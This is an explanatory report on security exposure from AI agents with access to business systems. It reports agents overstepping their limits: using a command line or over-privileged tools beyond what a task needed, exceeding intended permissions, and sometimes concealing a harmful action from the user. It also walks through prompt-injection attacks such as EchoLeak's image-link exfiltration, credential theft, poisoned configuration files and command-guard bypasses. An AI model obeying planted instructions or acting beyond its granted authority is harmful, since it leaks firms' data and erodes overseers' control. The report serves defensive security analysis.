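# AI agents with access to business systems: does cyber exposure grow with adoption?

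## What a business AI agent is and why its access matters

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through tools, whereas a chatbot only answers questions. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes a loop in which the agent makes a plan, takes a step, checks the result and revises the plan, repeating these steps until it finishes the job or has to ask a person. Businesses use agents to write software, manage calendars, triage customer requests and process bills. Each of these jobs requires access to business systems, such as a code repository, a mailbox or the accounts, and whoever controls the agent can use that access. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, warns that an agent's privileges directly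 determine how much risk it can introduce.

### An invoice, from the mailbox to the payment

Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview* describes how the Payables Agent, an AI agent in the company's Business Central business-management software, handles invoices that suppliers email as PDFs. A background process monitors the firm's mailbox. The agent picks up the unread email and files the PDF as an incoming document, and a text-recognition service extracts the amounts, dates and line items. The agent then looks for the supplier in the firm's records, first by registration number, then by similar names and addresses. If there is no exact match, it can run an AI search through the vendor list and past transactions. It proposes a ledger account for each line and writes a draft. A human supervisor checks the draft, which then becomes a purchase invoice for the firm to approve and post.

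The word "agent" here covers several pieces of software. The model takes in and produces text, but cannot open a mailbox or change a ledger by itself. The harness connects it to other software. The United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) defines the harness as the software and configuration through which a model receives context, proposes actions, uses tools, keeps track of its work and produces effects outside itself. For example, the model writes a request to search for a tax number, and the harness passes it to a tool, which is a program or service that can perform the search. The result is added to the model's input, and the model chooses the next step. This can happen many times in one task.

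Harnesses often connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard Anthropic created for linking models to outside data and services. A harness may run on the firm's own machines or on a provider's. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a harness does not by itself isolate the agent from the rest of the machine. Isolation requires separate controls in the environment where the agent runs.

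When a finance system receives a request, it checks whether the account that sent it has permission. According to Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent*, Payables Agent has its own user identity in Business Central, and an administrator decides what it may read and change. The agent uses the same screens as a human user, selecting buttons and filling in fields, and Microsoft has not hardcoded the order of the steps.

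Microsoft stops this agent well before payment. It cannot post an invoice, and if it creates a record for a new supplier, the record stays blocked until a person releases it. Other vendors offer agents that handle payments. SAP's *Accounts Payable Assistant* includes an agent that takes payment requests from emails and documents and triggers the payments. *Ramp Launches Accounts Payable Agents* (Bramwell, 2025) reported that the expense-management company Ramp had launched agents for invoice coding, approval and payment processing. These are product announcements, and they don't show how many checks a typical customer requires before a payment goes out.

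### Credentials and the identities behind them

A credential is a password, key or token that proves its holder may use a system. When the invoice agent requests supplier records, a credential goes with the request. The credential does not have to pass through the model, and OpenAI advises firms to keep credentials out of the text the model reads.

An OAuth token is a credential that lets one application act in another on a user's or firm's behalf without the password. In *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, Hardt (2012) gives the example of a printing service that needs a customer's photos from a photo-sharing site. If the customer hands over her password, the printing service gets far more access than it needs, and she can shut it out only by changing the password. With OAuth, she logs in to a server that the photo site trusts, and the server issues the printing service a token with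 a set scope and lifetime. OAuth can let an agent read a mailbox in the same way. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) identify OAuth as the Model Context Protocol's primary method for authorising agents.

OAuth limits what an application can access, but a thief can still use a stolen token. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework: Bearer Token Usage* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines a bearer token as one that any party that holds it can use, with no further proof of identity. Access can also last much longer than any single token, because an application may hold a refresh token, which it exchanges for new access tokens when the old ones expire.

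A non-human identity is an account or credential that belongs to software rather than a person, such as the Payables Agent's user account. *Introducing the OWASP NHI Top 10* (Skverer, 2025) lists service accounts, API keys (strings that programs use to identify themselves to one another) and OAuth apps as examples, and notes that none of them is new. Agents add to the software accounts that firms were already struggling to manage.

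Standing access is permission that stays valid whether or not a task needs it. An invoice agent with standing access to supplier records can read them even when it has no invoice to process, and so can anyone who steals its credential. The security company Palo Alto Networks observes that application accounts often accumulate such privileges and that firms rarely audit them after setup.

Code execution is the ability to write commands or programs and run them on a computer. An invoice lookup tool can only look up invoices, but a command line can do whatever the machine and the credentials on it allow. Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, calls this "ambient authority", because every command inherits the credentials and network connections of the environment where it runs. Goel also gave a simple agent a command line and plain tools for reading and writing files, then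 set it a task that needed only the file tools. The agent went beyond the file tools in four of ten runs. This was a tiny test of one agent, but it suggests that an agent will sometimes use access it doesn't need simply because it has it.

The standard remedy is least privilege, the rule that a user or program gets only the access its task requires. For conventional software, a developer can list that access in advance. But an agent chooses its own steps, and Booth and colleagues ask how a firm can establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict the agent's actions at deployment. If a firm grants too little access, the agent keeps stopping, so firms are tempted to grant broad access.

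### An employee, a program and an agent with the same job

In OpenAI's more complicated version of the invoice task, the firm's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and invoice processing depends on that service.

| | Employee | Conventional software | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved invoice | Reviews and submits it | Matches it to fixed rules and processes it | Interprets the request and processes it with approved tools |
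| Subscription about to lapse | Recognises a new commitment and refers it upward | Stops, because renewal falls outside its rules | May infer that renewal serves the task and try to pay |
| Main control | Approval policy for the role | Validation rules | Authority limited to the task, and an independent approval step |

If the supplier is on the approved list and the price is under the payment limit, every system along the way would accept the payment. But renewal means signing a contract, which nobody gave the agent the job of doing. OpenAI describes this gap with the phrase "a runtime credential is not task authority". Conventional access control mostly determines whether an account may use a payment system at all. That is often enough for a clerk, who can use judgement for the rest, and it is enough for a fixed program because the program cannot decide on its own to renew a contract.

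The renewal is OpenAI's illustration, not an incident, and the "may" in the table is important because developers train models to stop and ask. In an example from Anthropic, its model Claude is filing travel receipts when the expense system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap. Claude might ask permission before fetching the expense policy from a shared drive. Anthropic also reports that Claude checks in with users roughly twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones. But this training only makes an overstep less likely. If the agent has no permission to sign contracts, its judgement about when to sign them doesn't matter.

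### Measuring an agent's reach

OpenAI proposes three measures of how much a given agent puts at risk. An agent's *reachable surface* is the systems and data it can access, what it can do there, and where it can send things. Its *effective blast radius* is the harm it could still cause with enforced controls in place. Its *maximum completed effect* is the most serious result it can bring about before a person or a separate control has to approve the next step.

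Microsoft's invoice agent has a fairly broad reachable surface, including a mailbox, the vendor list and the transaction history. Its maximum completed effect is modest, because on its own it can finish only a draft or a blocked supplier record. If the same agent could also trigger payments, its maximum completed effect would be a transfer of money, even though the data it can read would hardly change. Its effective blast radius is harder to determine, because it depends on which controls hold when somebody tests them.

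A low maximum completed effect can make an agent seem safer than it is. In OpenAI's example, an agent summarises customer cases and drafts replies for a person to approve. The approval step controls only whether the reply is sent, and the sensitive records the agent has already read might leave by some other permitted route. Unlike a payment, which a firm can sometimes recover, a disclosure cannot be reversed.

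OpenAI gives no formula for these measures and offers them as a quick way to compare deployments. They are good enough to rank two agents but not to calculate an expected loss, which also depends on how often attackers succeed.

### Where firms put agents

**A coding agent on a developer's machine** usually has the widest technical access. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can use the filesystem, the command line and the network, and Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* argues that coding agents are of limited use without these. In Goel's typical case, the agent also has API keys stored in the environment and a connection to internal services. Its reach can extend past the machine if it may start the firm's automated build-and-release process, which often runs with credentials for live systems that the agent itself does not hold. OpenAI suggests that a coding agent may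 propose a change to the code but may not put it into production.

**An assistant inside office software** has access mainly to information rather than infrastructure. It works with email, calendars, shared documents and whatever else the user connects. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop assistant, starts with a single folder that the user selects, and each added connector gives it access to more. The usual problem is that an assistant is given more access than it needs. Guidance co-authored by the Australian Signals Directorate gives two examples: a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. Such an assistant also regularly reads messages from outsiders, which exposes it to prompt injection, where an attacker plants text that the agent treats as an instruction.

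**An agent built into a customer or finance system** tends to reach fewer systems, but its actions there can move money or change customers' accounts. Its access depends heavily on whose permissions apply. In preview documentation for developers who build their own Business Central agents, Microsoft says a task has only the permissions held by both the agent and the person who scheduled it. For example, if the person may delete customer records but the agent may not, the task cannot delete them. If the agent asks for help and a different person answers, the task continues with that person's permissions.

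Many agents lack such a rule. Goel describes a company-wide assistant that works under the company's own credentials, so employees can use it to get files they could not open themselves. An intruder with one junior employee's password could do the same.

These types overlap in practice, and one firm may use all of them. The distinction still matters because a survey that counts firms "using agents" puts a drafting tool in the same category as a program that can release payments.

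### Stronger attackers and wider access

AI can increase the damage from cyber attacks by strengthening attackers, for instance by helping them find software flaws faster. This threatens even firms that have never bought an AI product. AI can also increase the damage by giving attackers agents to take over, but only if victims have connected agents to their own systems. This report examines the damage that comes through victims' own agents. It covers attackers' use of AI only where that changes the odds of a takeover. In a takeover, an attacker gains use of an agent's authority by steering the agent, stealing its credentials or corrupting its software.

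The question is whether exposure grows with adoption. Exposure is the expected yearly loss from such takeovers, summed over all firms, and adoption is the share of firms that use agents at all. The comparison is complicated by depth of use, which is how many agents an adopting firm runs and how much access and autonomy they have, because depth can increase while adoption stays the same. Anthropic's engineers write that a year earlier they would have rejected outright the idea of giving Claude enough access to take down an internal service. That level of access is now routine at the company, although Anthropic would have counted as one adopting firm at both times.

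## How far one compromised agent can reach

An agent often has more access than its task needs from the moment it is set up. In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) give the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub, a site where firms keep their code. A user asks it to summarise the open issues in one repository, which takes two read-only tools. But if the user connected the assistant with an older type of GitHub token that gives general access to repositories, it has about 40 tools, including 16 that can change things, and the tools work in every repository the user can open.

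GitHub also offers a narrower token, but it would not cover a later request from the user to change code or work in a different repository.

### How access outgrows the task

An agent needs an identity to work under, and the quickest one to give it is its builder's. Markovic (2026), in *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it*, reports that the security company Nudge Security observed this among its customers, where agents that employees build inside project trackers, customer databases and automation tools often run on the builder's own OAuth grant or API key. An agent that a sales manager builds in the customer database can reach whatever the manager can reach, and it may keep that access after the manager changes jobs.

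Access spreads further when colleagues start using the agent. In *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) interviewed ten practitioners for the AI-governance company Credo AI. One, who works in healthcare, described an employee cleared to see patient records who builds an agent and shares it with a colleague who isn't. The colleague can then get the records through the agent, without any change to their own permissions. Firms create the same situation deliberately when many people share one agent with one account, as with Goel's company-wide assistant. The account needs access to anything its users might ask for, so it ends up with everyone's access combined.

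Pooling can also happen in the software between an agent and a business system. Under the Model Context Protocol, a program called a server holds the credentials and carries out the agent's requests. Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*, analysed the code of 6,137 such servers and found that 46.4% either lacked authorisation or reused an earlier approval without checking who was calling. Once one user has logged in, a server like this may carry out requests from anyone who can connect to it. Popular projects were no safer than obscure ones. The figure doesn't measure how many firms have the problem, because the study covered published projects, and a server running on one developer's laptop may only ever have one caller.

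An OAuth grant stays in place until someone revokes it, which Markovic reports often happens long after the employee has stopped using the tool. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a not-for-profit security organisation, only 21% of respondents had a formal process for retiring agents. Token Security, which sells security software for agents, commissioned that survey. Another Alliance survey, funded by the identity company Strata, collected 285 responses in September and October 2025. In that survey, 44% of respondents said their agents authenticate with static API keys, which keep working until someone replaces them.

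An agent also gains connections over time. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to systems that use the Model Context Protocol, describes servers that request more permissions with each new feature and keep them when a feature is dropped. Anyone who manipulates the agent gets the combined capabilities of all the tools it has loaded. Cybersecurity Insiders' *2026 AI Risk and Readiness Report* (2026), which the security vendor Netskope distributes under its own brand, puts agents' write access at 53% for collaboration tools, 40% for email, 25% for code repositories and 8% for identity providers. The figure for identity providers is the smallest but probably the most worrying, because they control who can log in to a firm's other systems.

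Some permissions create a risk only in combination. An agent can leak private records only if it can both read them and send data outside the firm. If it also reads material from strangers, a stranger can plant instructions there that tell it to leak the records. Parkinson and colleagues cite a reported case on GitHub in which a malicious instruction in a public repository steered an agent into reading its user's private repositories and publishing the contents, using only access the user had given it. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, make the general point that a series of individually authorised steps can produce a result that nobody authorised.

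Removing one of the two permissions afterwards may not help. Private records that an agent reads in the morning can still be in its working context in the afternoon, when somebody lets it send email. Parkinson and colleagues therefore propose judging each new request against everything the agent has had access to since its session began.

### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks that authority. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* introduced the name with a story from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, had permission to write files in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. The company's billing records were in the same directory.

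Users of the compiler could name a file to receive its debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The compiler had permission to write in that directory, so the operating system let it open the file, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

Hardy explains that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and its own special permission, and had no way to specify which one applied to a particular file. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until someone gave the compiler the extra permission. Hardy's solution was to have the user pass the permission along with the file, so that the compiler could write a user's output only where that user could write.

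The shared healthcare agent is a confused deputy in this sense, since the records system checks the agent's account and not the colleague's. Agents are also easier to confuse than compilers. The compiler took a file name from a user, where it expected a file name. An agent is open to prompt injection, so the person misdirecting it may be an outsider who sent the firm an email. Restricting the agent to its user's permissions would fix the healthcare case but would not stop an attack by email, because the agent would then be using the employee's authority on behalf of the outsider.

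### An invented firm with 20 systems

In this invented example, a firm has 20 systems. Each of the eight people on its operations team can reach 4 of them, but not the same 4, so the team as a whole can reach 14. The firm gives the team one agent with one account that covers all 14. For simplicity, assume that anyone who can read a system can also change it.

| What the attacker takes over | Systems the attacker can read | Systems the attacker can change without approval |
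|---|---|---|
| One employee's account | 4 | 4 |
| The team's agent | 14 | 14 |
| The agent, limited to the current user's access | 4 | 4 |
| The agent, with separate approval for changes | 14 | 0 |

An attacker who takes over the agent reaches 14 systems, or 70% of the firm's total, compared with 20% for one who takes over the employee's account. The agent has no access that the team lacked, but an attacker would need at least four employee accounts to reach all 14 systems, since three accounts cover 12 at most.

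Limiting the agent to the current user's access brings the number of reachable systems back to 4, as long as the attacker controls only one person's session. If the attacker instead plants an instruction in a document that the whole team uses, the agent may follow it with each person's permissions in turn, and the total rises back towards 14. An attacker who steals stored tokens for all eight people can reach all 14 immediately. A compromised agent can also reach all 14 if its own account still opens them and it has only been told to respect each user's permissions.

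Separate approval stops the attacker from changing any of the systems, assuming the approver notices a bad request, but the attacker can still read all 14. If a firm used both limits, the attacker could read 4 systems and change none.

A count of systems is a crude measure because it gives payroll the same weight as the canteen menu. Having 3.5 times the reach would mean 3.5 times the expected loss only if the systems were equally valuable and attackers took over the agent as often as they took over an employee.

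### How much access goes unused

The biggest dataset on unused access comes from Oso and the data-security company Cyera, which both sell products in this area. Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* covers 2.4 million workers and 3.6 billion permissions over 90 days. Workers used 4% of their permissions. Oso warns that the other 96% will become active exposure once agents inherit them.

Cyera's *96% of Enterprise Permissions Go Unused* (2026) reports that in most applications, only 4 in 100 workers did anything during the 90 days, and those who did used 17% of their permissions. People presumably build agents for the applications they work in, so the 83% that active users leave unused, though still large, is a better guide than the 96% to the unused access an agent would inherit.

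The published numbers are also hard to reconcile. If 4% of workers used 17% of their permissions and everyone held about the same number, total use would be below 1%, not the reported 4%. Perhaps active users hold far more permissions than idle ones, or perhaps the share of workers is for a typical application while the total covers all applications. An earlier version of the report by Oso described the 2.4 million people as "end users across production applications", which might include people who don't work for the firms.

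Oso counts a permission as one type of action on one type of record, so if a salesperson may view 500 deals and views one, that permission counts as fully used. In the same study, workers opened 9% of the sensitive records they could reach, and 31% of workers could modify or delete sensitive data. The companies sampled already pay for tools to manage access, so other companies could well be worse.

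None of this measures agents directly. For that, most of the evidence is from surveys, and the most detailed is Baron (2026), in *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI*. The Cloud Security Alliance ran it online in January 2026 and received 228 responses from IT and security professionals. Aembit, which sells access management for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. Respondents could report more than one arrangement:

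- 52% said their agents use an application or workload identity, meaning one that belongs to a piece of software.
- 43% said agents use shared service accounts.
- 36% said agents have their own dedicated identities.
- 31% said agents operate under a human user's identity.

Baron also asked what usually determines an agent's access. Only 18% said it depends on the agent's own permissions, while 23% said it depends on the person making the request. About half (52%) said agents at least sometimes inherit access meant for a person or another system. Agents often get more access than they need, according to 74%, although most of these only "somewhat" agreed. These percentages count respondents rather than agents, so a firm with one agent on a shared account and fifty on dedicated ones could be part of the 43%.

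Nudge Security bases its figures on direct observation of its customers' systems, which is better evidence than survey answers, at least for those customers. In the November 2026 results, the median organisation with any agents had seven, and about 44% had more than ten. Markovic reports only that agents "often" use borrowed credentials, without giving a percentage.

Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026), which the agent-security company Zenity commissioned, found that 53% of organisations say their agents occasionally or sometimes exceed intended permissions. Only 8% say this never happens, according to the Alliance's *AI Agent Security Starts with Scope Control* (2026). In the Alliance's example, a firm wants its procurement agent to suggest vendors, but the agent emails one to ask for a quote, which its account evidently allowed it to do. So the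 survey partly measures how often firms give agents permissions they never meant them to use.

Researchers with no product to sell have mostly examined published code. *SkillScope* (2026) tested 68,312 agent skills, which are packages that equip an agent for a particular kind of task, and confirmed excess privilege in 6,590, just under 10%. This is much lower than Oso's 96%, but *SkillScope* counts skills with actions beyond what the user's task requires, whereas Oso counts permissions that nobody used. *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (2025) examined 2,562 plugins for the protocol and found that 1,438 used network functions and 1,237 used system functions. These functions make the plugins powerful, but many plugins may need them. Neither study measures the access of agents running inside firms, for which vendors' figures are still the main source.

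### Whether agents add any reach

Software accounts with too much access are an old problem. Parkinson and colleagues cite a 2022 study that found 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub had more privilege than they needed. They also cite a vendor's analysis of cloud accounts, in which identities used just 1% of their permissions. A sceptic could add that an agent running on a sales manager's credentials has the same access as the manager, so an attacker could get as much by stealing the manager's password. If so, the agent gives attackers another way in but doesn't increase what they can reach.

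I think this is true of an agent that works for one person under that person's current permissions, adds no connections, and loses its access when the person does. In the invented firm, such an agent reaches the same 4 systems as its user. A firm that deployed hundreds of these agents could suffer more takeovers, but not larger ones.

Pooled access is the clearest exception. The team's agent can reach 14 systems, while no employee can reach more than 4. A traditional service account could have equally broad access, but it is typically used by a fixed program, and an intruder usually has to steal the account's credentials or break the software to make it do something else. The team's agent, however, accepts requests in ordinary language from eight people and reads documents written by many others.

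New connections can also extend an attacker's reach, though how far depends on the firm. An attacker who steals a session for an employee's mailbox may get only the mailbox. An agent that works across the mailbox, the file store and the customer database needs access to all three, so an attacker who compromises it may reach them all. The difference is small if the firm uses single sign-on and the employee's login already opens everything. Markovic explains that many AI integrations move data directly between cloud services, so security tools on the company network can't inspect it. Nudge found at least one Anthropic integration in 74% of organisations and at least one OpenAI integration in 67%.

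The argument that agents add risk through dormant permissions is weaker than the vendors suggest. An attacker in an employee's account can use permissions the employee never used, so in principle taking over the agent gives the attacker nothing more. An agent could add risk by using those permissions on its own initiative. Oso asserted in its earlier version that agents routinely test everything they can do. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested a related claim in 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario gave the agent a task and six tools that could each do it, three of them with more privilege than necessary. The researchers then made the lower-privilege tools fail temporarily, with connection errors for example, to see whether the agent would try another lower-privilege tool or move to a higher-privilege one.

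Six of the eleven models used a powerful tool unnecessarily in more than 30% of scenarios, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 did so in fewer than 10%. Failures made these choices much more common. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool straight away in only 5 scenarios, but in 13 after trying one lower-privilege tool and in 35 after trying two. The better models, at least, don't simply use whatever they are given, but a flaky connection makes them more likely to use a powerful tool unnecessarily. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, ran the same scenarios on eight models and found that labelling each tool with its privilege reduced unnecessary choices by as much as half. On most models, though, the labels alone mainly delayed the switch to a powerful tool until the model had tried the ordinary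 ones.

An agent's speed matters because firms are slow to respond. In the Zenity survey, 58% of organisations said they take five hours or longer to detect and respond to an agent incident. As a made-up example, an intruder who opens one record every ten seconds by hand would see 1,800 in five hours, while an agent that opens ten a second would get through 180,000. This comparison somewhat overstates the vendors' case, since an intruder with a stolen password can often write a script. An agent does add speed where the employee's account works only through a screen and the agent has a direct connection to the data.

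An agent can also reach less than the employee whose work it does. Microsoft's invoice agent, for example, cannot post an invoice, but the person supervising it may be able to. This does not seem to be the norm. Teleport (2026), which sells access controls, interviewed 205 security and platform leaders, and 70% said AI has more access than a human in the same role. Teleport also reports 4.5 times as many security incidents at firms that give AI systems excessive permissions as at firms that enforce least privilege. Some of that difference may be due to access, but firms that are careful about permissions are probably careful about other things too. Even a narrowly limited agent reduces what attackers can reach only if the firm removes access its employees no longer need.

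## How agents are taken over, and how often attacks succeed

Researchers have measured prompt injection far more thoroughly than any other way of taking over an agent. In the clearest recent cases of harm to firms, though, attackers got in through an exposed credential or an unpatched program. Attackers can also corrupt a tool or package that an agent depends on.

### Planting text for the agent to read

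To steer an agent, an attacker has to put text where the agent will read it. Email is the obvious place, because anyone can send it. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, a September 2026 document on the model's tests and safeguards, Anthropic describes an email with hidden instructions to forward the last month of internal messages to an outside address. When the user asks the agent to summarise the inbox, the agent reads the email and, if the attack works, forwards the messages as if the user had asked it to. The attacker doesn't need to pick a victim, because they can send the same email to a thousand inboxes.

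This is an indirect prompt injection, which NIST also calls agent hijacking. In a direct injection, the attacker is the user and types the instruction to the model.

The attack can fail at several points. The agent may never read the email, a filter may catch the instruction, or the model may not follow it. Even if the model does follow it, the agent may have no tool for sending mail, or the harness may block mail to an unknown address. Better training reduces only the chance that the model follows the instruction.

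### Why prompt injection has no complete fix

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. SQL injection is possible when a website carelessly inserts text a visitor typed, such as a name, into a database command. The visitor can type part of a command instead, and the database will run it. Developers now prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the visitor's text, so the database can never run that text as a command.

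A language model has no such separation. The firm's rules, the user's request and the stranger's email all reach it in one stream of tokens, or short pieces of text, and it predicts the next token from everything so far. A developer can label the email as untrusted and train the model to give less weight to instructions in it. But the label is also text in the stream, and nothing guarantees that the model will follow it.

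Hardy could repair the Tymshare compiler by passing the user's permission along with the file. David C argues that a language model, by contrast, is "inherently confusable", so a firm can make an attack less likely or less damaging but may never be able to rule it out. OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Anthropic warns that a model can resist established attack patterns and still be vulnerable to a new one.

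Attack success rates can still fall a long way, perhaps to one attempt in a thousand. But a developer can't inspect the model and prove that the next malicious email will fail, the way a database programmer can prove that a parameterised query blocks SQL injection.

### EchoLeak and what followed

In June 2025 Aim Labs, Aim Security's research team, disclosed a flaw it called EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. The attack began with an ordinary-looking email to an employee, who didn't have to open it. If the employee later asked Copilot a question about work, Copilot would search their mail and files and pick up the attacker's email along with confidential documents. The email contained instructions for Copilot to put confidential details into the web address of an image. When the employee's browser tried to load the image, it sent those details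 to the attacker.

Microsoft had defences at several of these points. One filter looked for injected instructions, but the researchers addressed the email's instructions to the human reader and never mentioned an AI. Copilot normally removed links to outside sites, but the researchers found a link format that it missed. The browser loaded images only from approved addresses, so they routed the request through a Microsoft service at one of those addresses.

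Displaying an image was enough to get data out, so Copilot did not need permission to send email. A firm that listed only its assistant's official tools would have missed that route. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers before the disclosure and said the flaw had affected no customers.

Researchers have since found similar flaws in agents that can do more than Copilot could. Microsoft (2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Code GitHub Action, which runs the coding agent inside a repository's automated workflows, could expose a workflow's secrets when the agent processed untrusted GitHub content. The technology publisher O'Reilly describes two more discoveries from the first half of 2026. Noma Security used a malicious GitHub issue to make an agent publish a private repository's contents, much like the case Parkinson and colleagues cite. Cato AI Labs found an injection that escaped the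 restricted environment where the coding tool Cursor runs commands, and reached the underlying operating system.

### Stealing the agent's credentials

A thief who has an agent's credential doesn't need to trick the model, and the agent may not even be running, so the model's resistance to prompt injection offers no protection. The credential won't work if it has expired or the firm has replaced it. The system may also refuse a login from an unfamiliar place, and narrow permissions limit what the thief can take.

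Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (November 2026) describes attackers searching GitHub for OAuth application secrets, which developers sometimes leave in code they publish. An application uses its secret to prove its identity when it asks for tokens, so anyone who finds the secret can act as the application. The attackers searched with ARTEX, an AI framework for testing computer security, and their AI agents then used the compromised applications inside the victims' organisations.

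*Hackers enlist Artex to scan GitHub repositories for exposed secrets* (Jones, 2026) also reports that from 28 October Microsoft's researchers saw logins from a single internet address to several customers' cloud environments, using working application credentials. In one case the attackers stole credentials and took data from Azure Key Vaults, where firms keep passwords and keys, and from cloud storage. They also abused the victim's Azure AI services.

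The compromised applications were not necessarily AI agents, though the same attack would work on an agent that connects through OAuth. The attackers did use AI. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six groups, among them Salt Typhoon and Onyx Sleet, that have used the ARTEX framework to speed up work they already did. Faster searching mainly raises the odds that an attacker finds an exposed secret before its owner replaces it. A secret from a supplier may give the attacker access to many firms at once, as in the compromise of the software company ConnectWise described in Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026).

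### Corrupting a tool or package

Here the attacker needs to get altered code or settings into something the agent loads, such as a plugin, a software package or a configuration file. Whatever is loaded runs with the agent's permissions, and the harmful code may take effect without any decision by the model. The attack fails if the firm installs only versions it has reviewed. It also achieves little if the tool runs in an environment with no credentials to steal and no outside connection.

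O'Reilly reports that the security company Wiz found a flaw in Amazon Q Developer, Amazon's coding agent. The agent automatically loaded and ran configuration files from any project folder a developer opened. Opening a stranger's project could therefore run the stranger's commands, with access to the developer's Amazon cloud account if the agent had inherited those credentials. In AutoGen Studio, a Microsoft program for building agents, a malicious web page loaded by the developer could reach a service on the developer's computer and start programs there.

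Some coding agents have a guard that checks each command before it runs. Adversa AI got past the guards on 10 of the 11 open-source coding agents it examined. The guards check the command as written, but the command line rewrites parts of it before running it, so a command could pass the check and then become harmful.

### Success rates in 2026 tests

The fullest public results on prompt injection come from a competition run by the security company Gray Swan. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, of which 8,648, or roughly 3%, succeeded. The success rate was lowest against Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5%, and highest against Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5%. By type of agent, it was 4.8% for agents using tools for jobs such as shopping and finance, 3.1% for agents that control a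 computer screen, and 2.5% for coding agents.

Participants could read the whole conversation in advance, knew exactly which action they had to trigger, and could watch the agent's response and try again. Real attackers usually lack these advantages, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound for attacks of this type, in which the attacker plants a single message. However, the rates are too low in one respect, because an attack normally counted only if the agent's final reply also concealed it from the user. Losing a customer list harms a firm even if the agent discloses the loss. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply concealed the action in about half of those.

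In a spring 2025 competition, attacks succeeded at a similar overall rate, more than 62,000 times in 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, according to The Decoder. The scenarios and the rules for success were different, so the similar rates don't show that agents failed to improve.

Newer models resist more of the attacks saved from Gray Swan's competitions. The Fable 5.1 system card reports that a single attempt on that model succeeded 0.1% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time. With 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 9.2% of the time against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most of the others. Anthropic published the comparison, but Gray Swan ran the tests, without the Claude models' special protections against prompt injection.

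OpenAI's figures are higher than Fable 5.1's, though the tests aren't comparable. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives average success rates of 2.94% to 3.77% for indirect attacks on the three GPT-5.6 models in August 2026. Direct attacks on one of these models, Sol, succeeded about 0.05% of the time.

A saved attack can't adapt to its target. Anthropic also tested Fable 5.1 against Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that had practised on the same coding and screen-control scenarios. To test browser use, Anthropic reused attacks that had worked in tests on an older Claude model.

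| Setting | Attempts allowed | Success without injection safeguards | Success with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier Shade attacker | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | 9.26% of attempts, 31 scenarios | 2.05% of attempts, 18 scenarios |
| Coding, stronger Shade attacker | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | 56.87% of attempts, 38 scenarios | 12.80% of attempts, 36 scenarios |
| Screen control, Shade attacker | 200 in each of 14 scenarios | 0.07% of attempts, 2 scenarios | 0.07% of attempts, 2 scenarios |
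| Browser use, reused attacks | 10 in each of 110 scenarios | 2.64% of attempts, 10 scenarios | None |

The safeguards in the coding and screen-control tests were probes that inspect a tool's output before the model acts on it. In the browser test, a second check could also block dangerous actions. Anthropic considers the test with the stronger coding attacker a stress test, in which conditions favor the attacker far more than they would in practice.

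The same model's scores therefore ranged from 0.1% to 57%, depending on the attacker and the agent's task. Fable 5.1 also didn't handle every request itself, because a classifier can pass requests that look like hacking to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the stronger coding test, about 64% of requests went to Opus 4.8, and all the successful attacks came through it. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests directly, and no attack on those succeeded. The classifier is meant to prevent misuse but seems to have made this agent easier to hijack, although the requests that triggered it may also have contained the more dangerous attacks.

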